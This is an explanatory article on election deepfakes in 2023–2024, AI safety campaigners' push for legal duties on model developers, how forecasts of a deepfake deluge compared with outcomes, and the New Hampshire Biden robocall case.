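# Election deepfakes as an argument for AI safety rules: the campaigns of 2023–2024 and what came of them

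## Deepfakes, AI safety advocates and duties on developers

A deepfake is an AI-generated image, voice or video of a real person that a reasonable viewer could take as real. In 2023 and 2024, with a record number of elections, many people expected deepfakes of candidates to mislead voters on a large scale. Some of the groups that pressed for laws against deepfakes worried mainly that far more capable AI systems could one day kill a great many people, or everyone. They wanted legal duties on the companies that train AI models, and deepfakes of candidates gave them a concrete argument for those duties.

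Legal and campaign definitions of "deepfake" differ on borderline cases. The EU definition, set out in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, covers convincing fakes of places, objects and events as well as people. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, the campaign group's summary of its own work, limits the word to fakes made without the subject's consent. So if a candidate clones her own voice to give a speech in a language she doesn't speak, the result may count as a deepfake under the EU definition but not under ControlAI's.

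### How people make deepfakes

In January 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described VALL-E, a Microsoft system that could imitate a voice it had not been trained on from a three-second recording. A compression program turns sound into a sequence of codes, and the model learns to predict the codes from the text and the codes that came before, much as a chatbot predicts words. To clone a voice, the user supplies the recording and the words to speak. The model continues the sequence in the same voice, and a decoder turns the new codes into sound. Earlier systems had trained on at most 600 hours of speech and did badly with unfamiliar voices. VALL-E trained on 60,000 hours from more than 7,000 people, and on one of its two test sets listeners rated the output as natural as real recordings.

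Face replacement software learns from many pictures of two people how to redraw one person's expressions on the other person's face, then does this to existing footage frame by frame. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), a policy paper from ControlAI, gives the example of DeepFaceLab, a program that users download onto their own computers. Its makers cannot see how people use it or withdraw copies that have been downloaded.

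Image generators need only a written description, not footage. During training, software adds noise to pictures and the model learns to reverse the process. Afterwards it can gradually turn noise into a picture that fits the user's prompt. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 brought a large jump in quality in 2022, and Stability AI released a rival, Stable Diffusion, the same year. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, where it could filter requests and ban users, whereas Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them without the developer seeing how they are used.

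Open weights also let people adapt a model to a particular victim. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied a common method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. It takes as few as 20 pictures of the person, about 15 minutes and a good consumer-grade computer. They counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people, which together had been downloaded close to 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined in detail, 96% targeted women, and many had labels suggesting sexual use. Political deepfakes are a small share of the total. Bentzen (2025), in *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, cites a 2023 report in which pornography made up 98% of deepfake videos online.

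Convincing fakes existed before 2022, but they took skill and time. Miotti and Wasil quote a 2023 US Department of Defense document, according to which a sophisticated fake used to take a professional days or weeks. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their votes for November. Paul Carpenter had made the audio. It took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to an NBC News report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Two months later OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) described a tool that could imitate a voice from a 15-second sample. OpenAI had built the tool in late 2022. Citing the risk of misuse and the election year, it decided against a wide release for the time being, which was possible only because it had never published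 the weights.

### Cheap fakes, misinformation and the liar's dividend

In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society, Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheap fake" for misleading media that someone makes without AI, by cutting, slowing, staging or relabelling real material. The standard example is a recording of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that someone slowed down that same year so that she seemed to slur her words. Many people who saw it on Facebook commented that she looked drunk, as MIT's *Slowing down footage* recounts.

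The difference matters for lawmaking because a rule requiring AI companies to filter their models' output does nothing about a video slowed down without AI. Such a rule would miss much of the manipulated media voters see, since Bentzen reports that elections in 2024 still involved more cheap fakes than deepfakes.

Either sort of fake can spread misinformation, which is false information, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Misinformation that is meant to deceive is called disinformation. Someone who clones a voice to fool a voter is producing disinformation, but a voter who forwards the recording in good faith is spreading misinformation.

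Deepfakes can do harm even when a recording is real, because once people know that AI can imitate anyone, a politician caught out by the recording can claim that AI made it. The advantage gained by dismissing a genuine recording in this way is called the liar's dividend. Bentzen ties it to growing public awareness of deepfakes. This is a problem for campaigners, because prominent warnings about fakes could make the excuse more believable.

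### Who the AI safety advocates are

AI safety advocates are groups and individuals who campaign on AI mainly because of catastrophic AI risk. This is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on a vast scale, up to human extinction, through misuse or loss of human control. A terrorist might misuse a model to help design a pathogen, for example. Loss of control means AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can no longer stop them.

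The advocates' best-known public claim is a sentence from May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among its signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence does not mention elections or deepfakes. But in the same release the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, counted misinformation among the immediate risks of AI and urged governments to address the risk of extinction as well, so the two subjects were linked from early on.

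Four organisations recur in the deepfake campaigns. ControlAI, founded by Andrea Miotti, is a non-profit that operates in Britain and the United States, and its *About Us* gives human extinction as its central concern. By 2026 it was asking for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, and declining to support policies that do not deal with extinction risk. The Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark, has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme large-scale risks, according to Cumming's *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes* (2024). It too later organised a call for a ban on superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developing it is safe (Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the co-signers).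 The AI Policy Institute, founded by Daniel Colson, polls American voters about AI and takes the results to policymakers and journalists.

Encode fits the label less well. It began in 2020 as Encode Justice, when Sneha Revanur, then 15, organised against a California ballot measure that would have expanded the use of biased algorithms in the justice system. Its concern then was present-day unfairness rather than extinction. In a later interview with Qureshi (2026), Revanur described Encode's work as building power "for the cause of AI safety".

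These groups had allies with no particular position on extinction risk from AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women among its campaign's supporters. Both had their own reasons to want a law, since actors want to protect their voices and faces, and women are the main victims of sexual deepfakes.

### Four parties who can bear a duty

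A law against deepfakes can bind the person who makes or spreads the fake, the platform that carries it, the provider of the tool used to make it, or the developer of the underlying model.

Punishing the maker is the most familiar approach. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, authentic or synthetic, without their consent, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Where no deepfake law applies, regulators use older laws. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) imposed a $6 million penalty on Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden calls, under the Truth in Caller ID Act. That act covers disguising who is calling, so it would also have applied if a human impressionist had voiced the calls.

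Platforms' duties begin once a fake is circulating. Since 19 May 2026 the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required them to remove an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement.

A duty on the tool's provider applies before the fake exists. In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to keep AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes off its market unless they have adequate technical safeguards. The amendment gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the prohibition covers nudifier apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude.

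A developer obligation is a legal duty on the company that trains an AI model, rather than on the person who misuses it or the platform that spreads the result. Miotti and Wasil proposed holding developers liable for negligence unless they could show that they had used techniques to stop their models from producing deepfakes, and that users could not easily get around those techniques. Developers would also have to guarantee that their training data contained no illegal material. An open letter of February 2024 made a similar demand, and over 400 people had signed it by the time Insurance Journal (2024) covered it.

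Provider and developer are often the same company. OpenAI trained DALL-E and also runs the service through which people use it, so a duty on either role falls on OpenAI. Open-weight models separate the roles. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion, Civitai hosts variants adapted by other people, and users run them on their own computers. A duty on Civitai would leave the original model in circulation, while a duty on Stability AI would have to apply before release because downloaded copies cannot be recalled. Even a conscientious developer might struggle to comply, since Hawkins and colleagues consider it difficult for open developers to prevent deepfakes completely when later training is so effective at changing what a model does.

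### Why the developer matters most to people who fear catastrophe

Any of these duties might do some good against fake nudes or deepfakes of candidates, and choosing among them is partly a practical matter. But most are of little use to someone who fears catastrophe. If an AI system escapes human control, there is no deepfake maker to prosecute or post to take down, and if a terrorist uses a model to start a pandemic, a prison sentence comes too late. Safeguards in the tool help more, but a person who has downloaded the model's weights may be able to remove them. That leaves duties on the company that decides what to train and whether to release it. There are also few such companies and billions of potential misusers. This difference was central to the campaigners' idea of a "deepfake supply chain", which runs from the model developer through the model and computing providers to the person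 who makes a fake.

Advocates may also want a first law because it could make later ones easier to pass and enforce. Revanur told Qureshi that the real gain from recent AI laws in California and New York was regulatory capacity in those states, since many companies were already writing the safety plans that the laws require. By the same reasoning, a developer obligation on deepfakes could be useful because legislators would have accepted that a company is responsible for what its model can do, and some agency would have staff who know how to check. An entry point is an issue people already care about that someone uses to win a hearing or a law for a wider concern. Miotti and Wasil came close to describing deepfakes this way when they concluded that the issue was a chance to put guardrails in place against later threats from AI.

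A deepfake law might pass on its legal principle, and perhaps some of its machinery, to a law against AI catastrophe, but it would contain little of the technical substance that such a law needs. A company could be very good at getting an image model to refuse to make fake nudes of a classmate, which is a matter of filters and training data, and still be hopeless at keeping control of a system more capable than its developers, which is an unsolved research problem.

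Did the election issue win obligations on developers, or did legislators put the new duties on people who make deepfakes, platforms and tool providers? And did comparing the election forecasts with the elections affect belief in the wider warnings? Belief is harder to trace than legislation. The 2023 statement contains no date, probability or mechanism, so nothing that happened in an election could contradict it. A failed election forecast could still damage its credibility if people decided that those who had been wrong about deepfakes were probably wrong about extinction too. That depends largely on whether the same people had made both predictions.

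## What was predicted for the elections of 2024, and by whom

Forecasters made quite different predictions about deepfakes in the 2024 elections, some much easier to get right than others. Most of the predictions fall under one of four claims, which concern volume, deception, votes and trust. In retrospect, people tend to treat them as a single forecast. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of AI-made political material, refers to "widespread predictions" of a "deepfake deluge".

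The volume claim was that there would be a great many deepfakes of candidates. It would have come true if researchers had found deceptive deepfakes in most major elections, and at least about as many of them as cheap fakes.

The deception claim is that deepfakes would fool many people. Confirming it would take surveys in which a sizeable share of voters remembered a fake and thought it was real. View counts aren't enough, because people also watch fakes as jokes or share them to complain about them.

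The claim about votes is that deepfakes would change how people voted, whether they voted, or who won. Changing the winner is difficult. Suppose that without any fakes a candidate would win by 51% to 49% among a million voters. To reverse the result, a fake would have to make more than 10,000 of the leader's supporters switch to the other candidate. If one voter in five sees the fake, it reaches about 102,000 of the leader's supporters, and roughly one in ten of them would have to switch. If it only persuades people to stay at home, roughly one in five would have to do so. In a race with a margin of a few hundred votes, a tiny effect would be enough.

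The trust claim is that people would stop believing evidence in general, including genuine recordings. To confirm it, researchers would have to show people real footage year after year, find that belief in it was falling, and rule out other causes. This is the broadest of the four claims, and it doesn't depend on the other three, because warnings about deepfakes might lead voters to doubt everything even if they never saw one.

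A statement that deepfakes will mislead millions of voters in 2024 is a firm forecast and can turn out false, but it is hard to see what would refute a warning that they could do so or that they are a growing threat.

### Earlier alarms, 2018 to 2020

People had worried about deepfakes in two earlier American elections. In 2018, IEEE Spectrum reported that a group of researchers had bet on whether, by the end of that year, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before being debunked. The bet was an unusually good forecast because its outcome could be clearly determined. No such video appeared. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes in June 2019, the committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, spoke of nightmarish possibilities for the 2020 election.

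A few months before that hearing, OpenAI had made a related argument about text. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. It at first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate abuse. It then released larger versions in stages, and the whole model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The staged release was a precaution rather than a forecast about any election, but it showed an AI developer treating false information as a reason to hold a model back.

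Good examples of political deepfakes were still scarce after the 2020 election. *The Emerging Threats of Deepfake Attacks and Countermeasures* (2020) gives the altered video of Nancy Pelosi as its notable case of the political threat, though that video was a cheap fake rather than a deepfake. It puts the video's views and shares on Facebook at over 2.5 million.

### The forecasts of spring 2023

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology and appeared in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, said in a talk on 9 March 2023 that "2024 will be the last human election," according to the Center's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). They explained that people would still hold office, but whoever had the most computing power would win. They expected AI to write the campaign messages, test them on the entire population, and run bots that spent years befriending voters to persuade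 them.

Taken literally, the claim that 2024 would be the last human election is hardly a forecast about 2024. It implies that humans would still decide that election and that the trouble would start with the next one, so nothing that happened in November 2024 could have shown it to be wrong. The claim is also more about persuasion than about deepfakes. The Connector mocked it within weeks, in *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*.

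In the same talk, Raskin made a strong version of the trust claim and gave it a date. After playing a voice that software had cloned from three seconds of speech, he said that 2023 was the year in which "all content-based verification breaks". He meant that nobody would be able to tell from a voice or a video who they were dealing with.

Whether Harris and Raskin count as AI safety advocates is debatable. They began with a survey in which, as they described it, half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. But they told the audience that runaway AI, though a real concern, was not their topic.

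On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The first of its four questions was "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The other three were about jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and loss of control of civilisation. The question about propaganda doesn't mention deepfakes or elections, and implies at most that AI would increase the volume of false information.

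Later in the letter, the signatories ask for institutions to cope with the "political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause". This wording is firmer because it uses "will" rather than "could", but it gives no date, and many things might count as a disruption to democracy.

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, a few weeks before he signed the statement on extinction, he said he feared that fake content would multiply until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore" (Fortune, 2023). Nguyen, in *'Godfather of AI' warns that 'bad actors like Putin or DeSantis'*, reports that Hinton told MIT Technology Review such people wanted AI tools for "winning wars or manipulating electorates". He was describing what he thought they wanted, and did not predict that they would succeed in 2024.

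Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 with a recording that sounded like him. He then explained that ChatGPT had written the words and that software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the voice. He asked, what if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership? *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows that his "biggest nightmare" was nevertheless the loss of jobs.

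At the hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expressed worry about elections, but not about deepfakes of candidates. Senator Josh Hawley had described a study in which language models predicted people's answers to opinion surveys, and asked whether campaigns or foreign powers might use such predictions to influence voters. Altman called this "one of my areas of greatest concern" and turned to models' ability to persuade people in one-to-one conversation. He was "nervous about it" because an election was due the following year and the models were improving. He added that people had quickly learned to distrust photoshopped images and that this would be similar, "but on steroids". Hawley's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity*, ends its quotation at "greatest concern", leaving out Altman's remarks about chatbots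 and about people learning to adapt.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the technology, made the firmest prediction that day. He testified that AI systems "can and will create persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen", and that outsiders "will use them to affect our elections". This is a volume claim that leans towards the votes claim, although using something to affect an election is not the same as affecting it. At the same hearing Marcus suggested that AI able to match people in all areas might be 50 years away, so his warning did not rest on superintelligence being imminent.

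### The World Economic Forum's ranking

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, ranked misinformation and disinformation together as the biggest global risk over the next two years. According to the Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), they "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies", and generative AI was making them worse.

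The World Economic Forum based its ranking on a survey of 1,490 people from universities, business, government and civil society, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. The survey asked them to assess the severity of various risks over one, two and ten years. They answered in September 2023, before the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. They rated false information of every kind, whether or not AI had produced it, but Commercial Risk's *AI-driven disinformation tops WEF's global risk list as elections loom* reported that the AI-driven kind had come first. The same respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" sixth over ten years but only 29th over two, which suggests that they did not expect AI to wreck the elections of 2024.

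The Forum also warned that, in response to false information, those in power might exploit public unease to restrict internet freedom and suppress dissent. ASIS International's *In a Vital Election Year, Disinformation Woes Top the Chart* quotes this warning.

Misinformation stayed near the top of the list after the elections. The January 2025 report again ranked it first over two years. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked it fifth among risks for the current year, with 7% of respondents choosing it as the top one. In the same report it came second over two years and fourth over ten, according to Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026*. Adverse outcomes of AI had barely moved, at 30th over two years and fifth over ten, according to Dawn's *Geo-economic confrontation emerges as top risk for 2026*. A survey like this measures how worried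 people are. Its two-year window moves forward with every edition, and respondents never have to say whether the previous window turned out as they had expected.

### Forecasts in the election year

ControlAI and the open letter *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (February 2024) called for laws and warned about deepfakes. Miotti and Wasil wrote that fakes can be used to "sway the results of elections", a claim about what is possible. They also called the spread of deepfakes "a growing threat to democratic processes around the world", a phrase that also appears in the open letter's paragraph on elections.

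That paragraph was one of eight giving reasons to sign, alongside others on pornography, fraud and the livelihoods of performers. The drafters noted that not all signatories would agree with every reason. Under the heading "Mass confusion", they made a point closer to the trust claim, that it was becoming "harder and harder to know what is real on the internet". Andrew Critch, the Berkeley AI researcher who led the drafting, said in Verdict's *Over 300 global experts urge governments to tackle deepfake threats* that deepfakes were already doing growing harm to "the functioning of democracy". ControlAI did not mention elections on its own campaign page, which lists the uses of deepfakes as sexual imagery, fraud and misinformation.

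Late in 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned that deepfakes might sway the next general election, according to City AM's *'Election bot takeover'*. The Week's *How AI might influence democracy in 2024* paraphrased Robert Buckland, a former justice secretary, as saying that the country was not ready for a "deepfake general election". In February 2024 the home secretary, James Cleverly, warned that hostile countries could flood social media with fake videos to sway voters, according to *UK election faces threat of rigging by Britain's enemies using AI deepfakes* (Sankaran, 2024).

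Technology companies, which sell the tools, made blander statements. In the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), they wrote that AI was creating "new opportunities as well as challenges for the democratic process". Their actions suggest they were somewhat more worried than that. Google had already decided to restrict its chatbot before the American vote, citing an "abundance of caution".

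Journalists and academics used the most colourful language. In October 2023 Nancy Gibbs, director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center on media and politics, said that 2024 would be remembered as "the first AI election", Harvard Magazine (2023) reported. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, wrote that experts agreed 2024 was "set to be the year of AI-driven deepfakes". In March Fortune (2024) described authorities around the world "scrambling" for safeguards, and noted that the EU's labelling rules would come too late for its June elections. Al-Rodhan (2024), in *AI threatens elections and accountable governance*, discussed an "existential threat" to the world's elections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, a sceptical essay, quotes other examples, including a 2023 reference to a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

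Matthew Feeney, a technology policy specialist, argued against the outright bans that ControlAI supported. But like the campaigners, he predicted that harmful deepfakes would proliferate. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK General Election* that people should expect this whatever Parliament did.

### Who made firm forecasts

| Date | Speaker | Kind of speaker | Claim made | Type | Firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
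| 9 March 2023 | Harris and Raskin | Technology critics | "all content-based verification breaks this year"; 2024 "the last human election" | Trust; votes (after 2024) | Yes |
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | AI safety advocates | Should machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth"? | Volume | No |
| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Computer scientist | People would "not be able to know what is true anymore" | Trust | No |
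| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman | AI company | Persuasion by chatbots "a significant area of concern" | Votes | No |
| 16 May 2023 | Gary Marcus | Academic | AI "will create persuasive lies"; outsiders "will use them to affect our elections" | Volume; partly votes | Yes |
| October 2023 | Nancy Gibbs | Academic | 2024 "the first AI election" | Unclear | Yes |
| Late 2023 | National Cyber Security Centre | Government agency | Deepfakes might sway the UK election | Votes | No |
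| Late 2023 | Robert Buckland | Politician | UK not ready for a "deepfake general election" | Unclear | No |
| January 2024 | World Economic Forum | Business forum | False information "may radically disrupt electoral processes" | Votes | No |
| February 2024 | Miotti and Wasil | AI safety advocates | Deepfakes "a growing threat to democratic processes" and able to sway results | Votes | No |
| 16 February 2024 | Technology companies | Companies | "challenges for the democratic process" | Unclear | No |
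| 21 February 2024 | *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* | AI safety advocates and others | "growing threat"; "harder and harder to know what is real" | Volume; trust | No |
| 26 February 2024 | James Cleverly | Politician | Hostile states could flood social media with fakes | Volume | No |
| 2024 | GIJN | Journalists | "the year of AI-driven deepfakes" | Volume | Yes |
| 2 May 2024 | Al-Rodhan | Academic | Elections face an "existential threat" | Votes | No |
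| Mid-2024 | Matthew Feeney | Policy specialist | Expect harmful deepfakes "to proliferate" | Volume | Yes |

Five of these sixteen speakers made firm forecasts: two academics, a journalists' network, a critic of the proposed bans, and Harris and Raskin, counted as one. AI safety advocates made one of the five forecasts if Harris and Raskin count as advocates, and none otherwise. The exact fractions mean little because these are prominent statements, not a random sample. But the organisations that used deepfakes as an argument for duties on developers were among the more careful speakers, and nobody on the list said flatly that deepfakes would decide a particular election in 2024.

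A reader who came across "a growing threat to democratic processes" in February of a record election year would reasonably have expected something bad to happen that year, even if the wording was too cautious to be proved wrong. But critics who say the advocates made a failed prediction need to be able to point to it.

### What the public expected

Ordinary Americans went further in their predictions than most of the people warning them. In October 2023 the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked adults whether AI would increase the spread of false and misleading information in the coming election, decrease it, or make no real difference. Of those asked, 58% expected an increase and 6% a decrease. This is roughly the volume claim, though it covers text as well as deepfakes.

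In April 2024, Elon University asked a stronger question, how likely AI was to affect the presidential election through fake information, video and audio. Seventy percent of respondents thought this very or somewhat likely. They were also asked about manipulation of social media and attempts to persuade some people not to vote, and 78% thought at least one of the three likely. Most respondents therefore accepted some form of the votes claim, but "somewhat likely" is a weak commitment, and asking about three abuses makes it easier to agree with at least one.

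Other surveys measured concern rather than expectation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of respondents were concerned about people using AI to create fake content. That question wasn't about elections, and people can be concerned about something they think is improbable.

The essay also cites a large survey of AI researchers, in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information, and 79% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The questions covered the coming decades, so the answers are not a forecast for 2024. But they suggest that people who raised the issue out of fear of advanced AI shared a concern that was common among AI researchers.

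### Who forecast a small effect

Some researchers said in advance that the fear was exaggerated. In March 2023, after Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers and its weights leaked, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that the model would not lead to a tidal wave of misinformation, as they recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. This firm forecast contradicted even the volume claim, at least for misinformation in general. They repeated the argument in a later essay.

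In October 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study media and persuasion, published a paper calling fears about generative AI and misinformation "overblown". CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* calls the paper canonical. They did not rule out a larger supply of false material, but they disagreed with predictions that deepfakes would deceive voters and change votes, expecting little effect on what people believed or did. The philosopher Dan Williams argued similarly in early 2024 that AI-based disinformation was probably not a major threat to democracy.

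Several institutions stood between these sceptics and the alarmed majority. In February 2024 the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections* listed deepfakes among the risks, but held that the leading technological threat was the distribution of false and hateful content, not its creation with AI. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* observed that, a year after the first frenzy over AI, the technology had changed the information landscape less than people had anticipated. The paper still expected trouble from last-minute fakes designed to keep people from voting.

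By May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had found signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, and no clear evidence that it had changed a result, TechInformed reported. They were more worried about trust. LBC's *Action needed to protect election from AI disinformation, study says* (2024) reported that they warned deepfakes were eroding confidence in the integrity of elections and urged British regulators to act before the vote that July.

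## From a faked candidate to duties on the model's developer

In their ControlAI paper of February 2024, Miotti and Wasil argued that removing deepfakes and prosecuting their makers wouldn't be enough, and that the law should also bind the companies that train the models. Their argument is short:

1. Almost anyone can make a deepfake. It takes no programming, and some free apps do it in under 30 seconds, so there are billions of potential makers.
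2. Only a handful of groups can build powerful models, and a few big companies supply most large-scale computing power.
3. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or see what they do with it.
4. So punishing makers won't stop deepfakes, and everyone who supplies the technology should be liable for failing to take reasonable steps against them.

The fact that billions of people can make deepfakes doesn't by itself show that developers should have to prevent them. Billions of people could also write a blackmail letter, and nobody thinks that paper manufacturers should have to prevent that. It matters more whether the police can find the people responsible soon enough, and Miotti and Wasil have better evidence on this. In January 2024 more than 100 deepfake adverts of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, promoted an investment scam on Facebook and may have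 reached 400,000 people. The same group had run another deepfake scam months earlier, and Miotti and Wasil knew of no legal action against it. At a New Jersey high school, where boys had made sexual deepfakes of over 30 girls, the victims reportedly didn't know which of their classmates were responsible.

The claim that there are only a handful of developers was doubtful even in early 2024. For images, Miotti and Wasil name OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and Midjourney, but also count the makers of DeepFaceLab and a similar program, FaceSwap. For voices, the security firm Pindrop had samples from more than 100 speech systems commonly used for deepfakes, according to Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account*. A great many people also modify models that someone else has trained, and *On Regulating Downstream AI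 Developers* (2025) predicts more harm as their number grows. Still, a regulator could plausibly deal with a hundred companies, but not with a billion users.

It is true that downloaded models can't be recalled, but this also limits what the law could achieve. A law passed in 2024 could have changed only later models, so a determined faker can still do at least as much as the copies already on people's computers allow.

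### What each company would have to do

Miotti and Wasil propose liability for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, so a company wouldn't be liable just because someone made a deepfake with its product.

| Party | Proposed duty | Comparison offered |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Reduce the model's ability to make sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, or make it refuse; show that users can't easily get round this; keep illegal material out of the training data | Makers of GPS chips, which must stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons |
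| Model provider | Monitor use; detect people trying to make deepfakes and cut them off; offer the model only through a connection that the provider can withdraw; require verified accounts | Banks, which must identify customers and watch for money laundering |
| Computing provider | Monitor use; know who the customers are; cut off those making deepfakes | Banks again |
| Deepfake maker | Criminal penalties, and damages for victims | Laws against making child sexual abuse material |

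They also compare the scheme to how society deals with child sexual abuse material and malware, where, they say, the law doesn't place all the responsibility on the end user.

The duty on training data is the easiest to defend. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge collection of images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. The organisation behind the collection withdrew it, but no law had required it to check for such material. Miotti and Wasil ask for a "guarantee" that training data contain nothing illegal, though their fuller explanation would accept reasonable techniques for keeping illegal material out. Child sexual abuse material is illegal whatever its intended use, so a developer can look for it without guessing at a user's intentions.

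Deepfakes of adults are different because ControlAI's definition depends on consent, and the model has no information about whether Biden agreed to a recording of his voice. A GPS chip only has to measure its own speed. Banks are a better comparison because they also have to judge people's purposes from incomplete evidence. But Stability AI doesn't handle a picture made on someone's own computer the way a bank handles its customers' money, which is why Miotti and Wasil want providers to keep their models on servers they control.

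### The New Hampshire robocall

The main election example in the paper is the fake Biden call of January 2024. The FCC, the American communications regulator, later reconstructed the events. On the morning of Saturday 20 January, the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician. Kramer had included the word "malarkey", a favourite of Biden's. Carpenter made two versions with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and sent them back little more than an hour later. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

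To make the calls look local, Kramer set the caller ID to the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. On Sunday evening, Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of its sister company, Life Corporation. Some of the calls entered the phone network through Lingo Telecom. Within minutes, puzzled voters were calling the former chair back.

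Writing soon after this, Miotti and Wasil thought that under existing law the maker of the fake might face federal election fraud charges, but the companies whose services had made it possible would face no consequences. Under the law they proposed, the maker would clearly be liable, and so would any company that had been negligent in monitoring or verifying its users. Malicious users could reach deepfake technology only through company servers, where the company could spot suspicious requests. They expected this to reduce election deepfakes substantially.

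The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) charged Kramer with 13 counts of voter suppression and 13 of impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party hadn't sanctioned it, and his lawyers said he hadn't impersonated a candidate, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count that went to trial.

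The FCC had more success, at least on paper. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total to $6 million because the conduct was so bad. Insurance Journal reported in December 2025 that Kramer had refused to pay. In June 2026, in a case about other companies, the Supreme Court held that such penalties become mandatory only if the Justice Department sues to collect them (Roll Call, *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process*, 2026). The Court explained that the department has five years from the date of the order to sue, and may choose not to. If the same reasoning applies to Kramer, the government has until September 2029 to sue him.

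Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued. Kramer never appeared, so the court ruled against him by default, and in November 2025 it ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from doing anything similar. He says he won't pay that either. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), all three voters had realised that the call wasn't from Biden and had voted. Three people who chose to sue aren't a representative sample, so we can't infer much about the other recipients from them. But Miotti and Wasil's phrase "interfered with the New Hampshire primary" describes what Kramer attempted more accurately than it describes any known effect.

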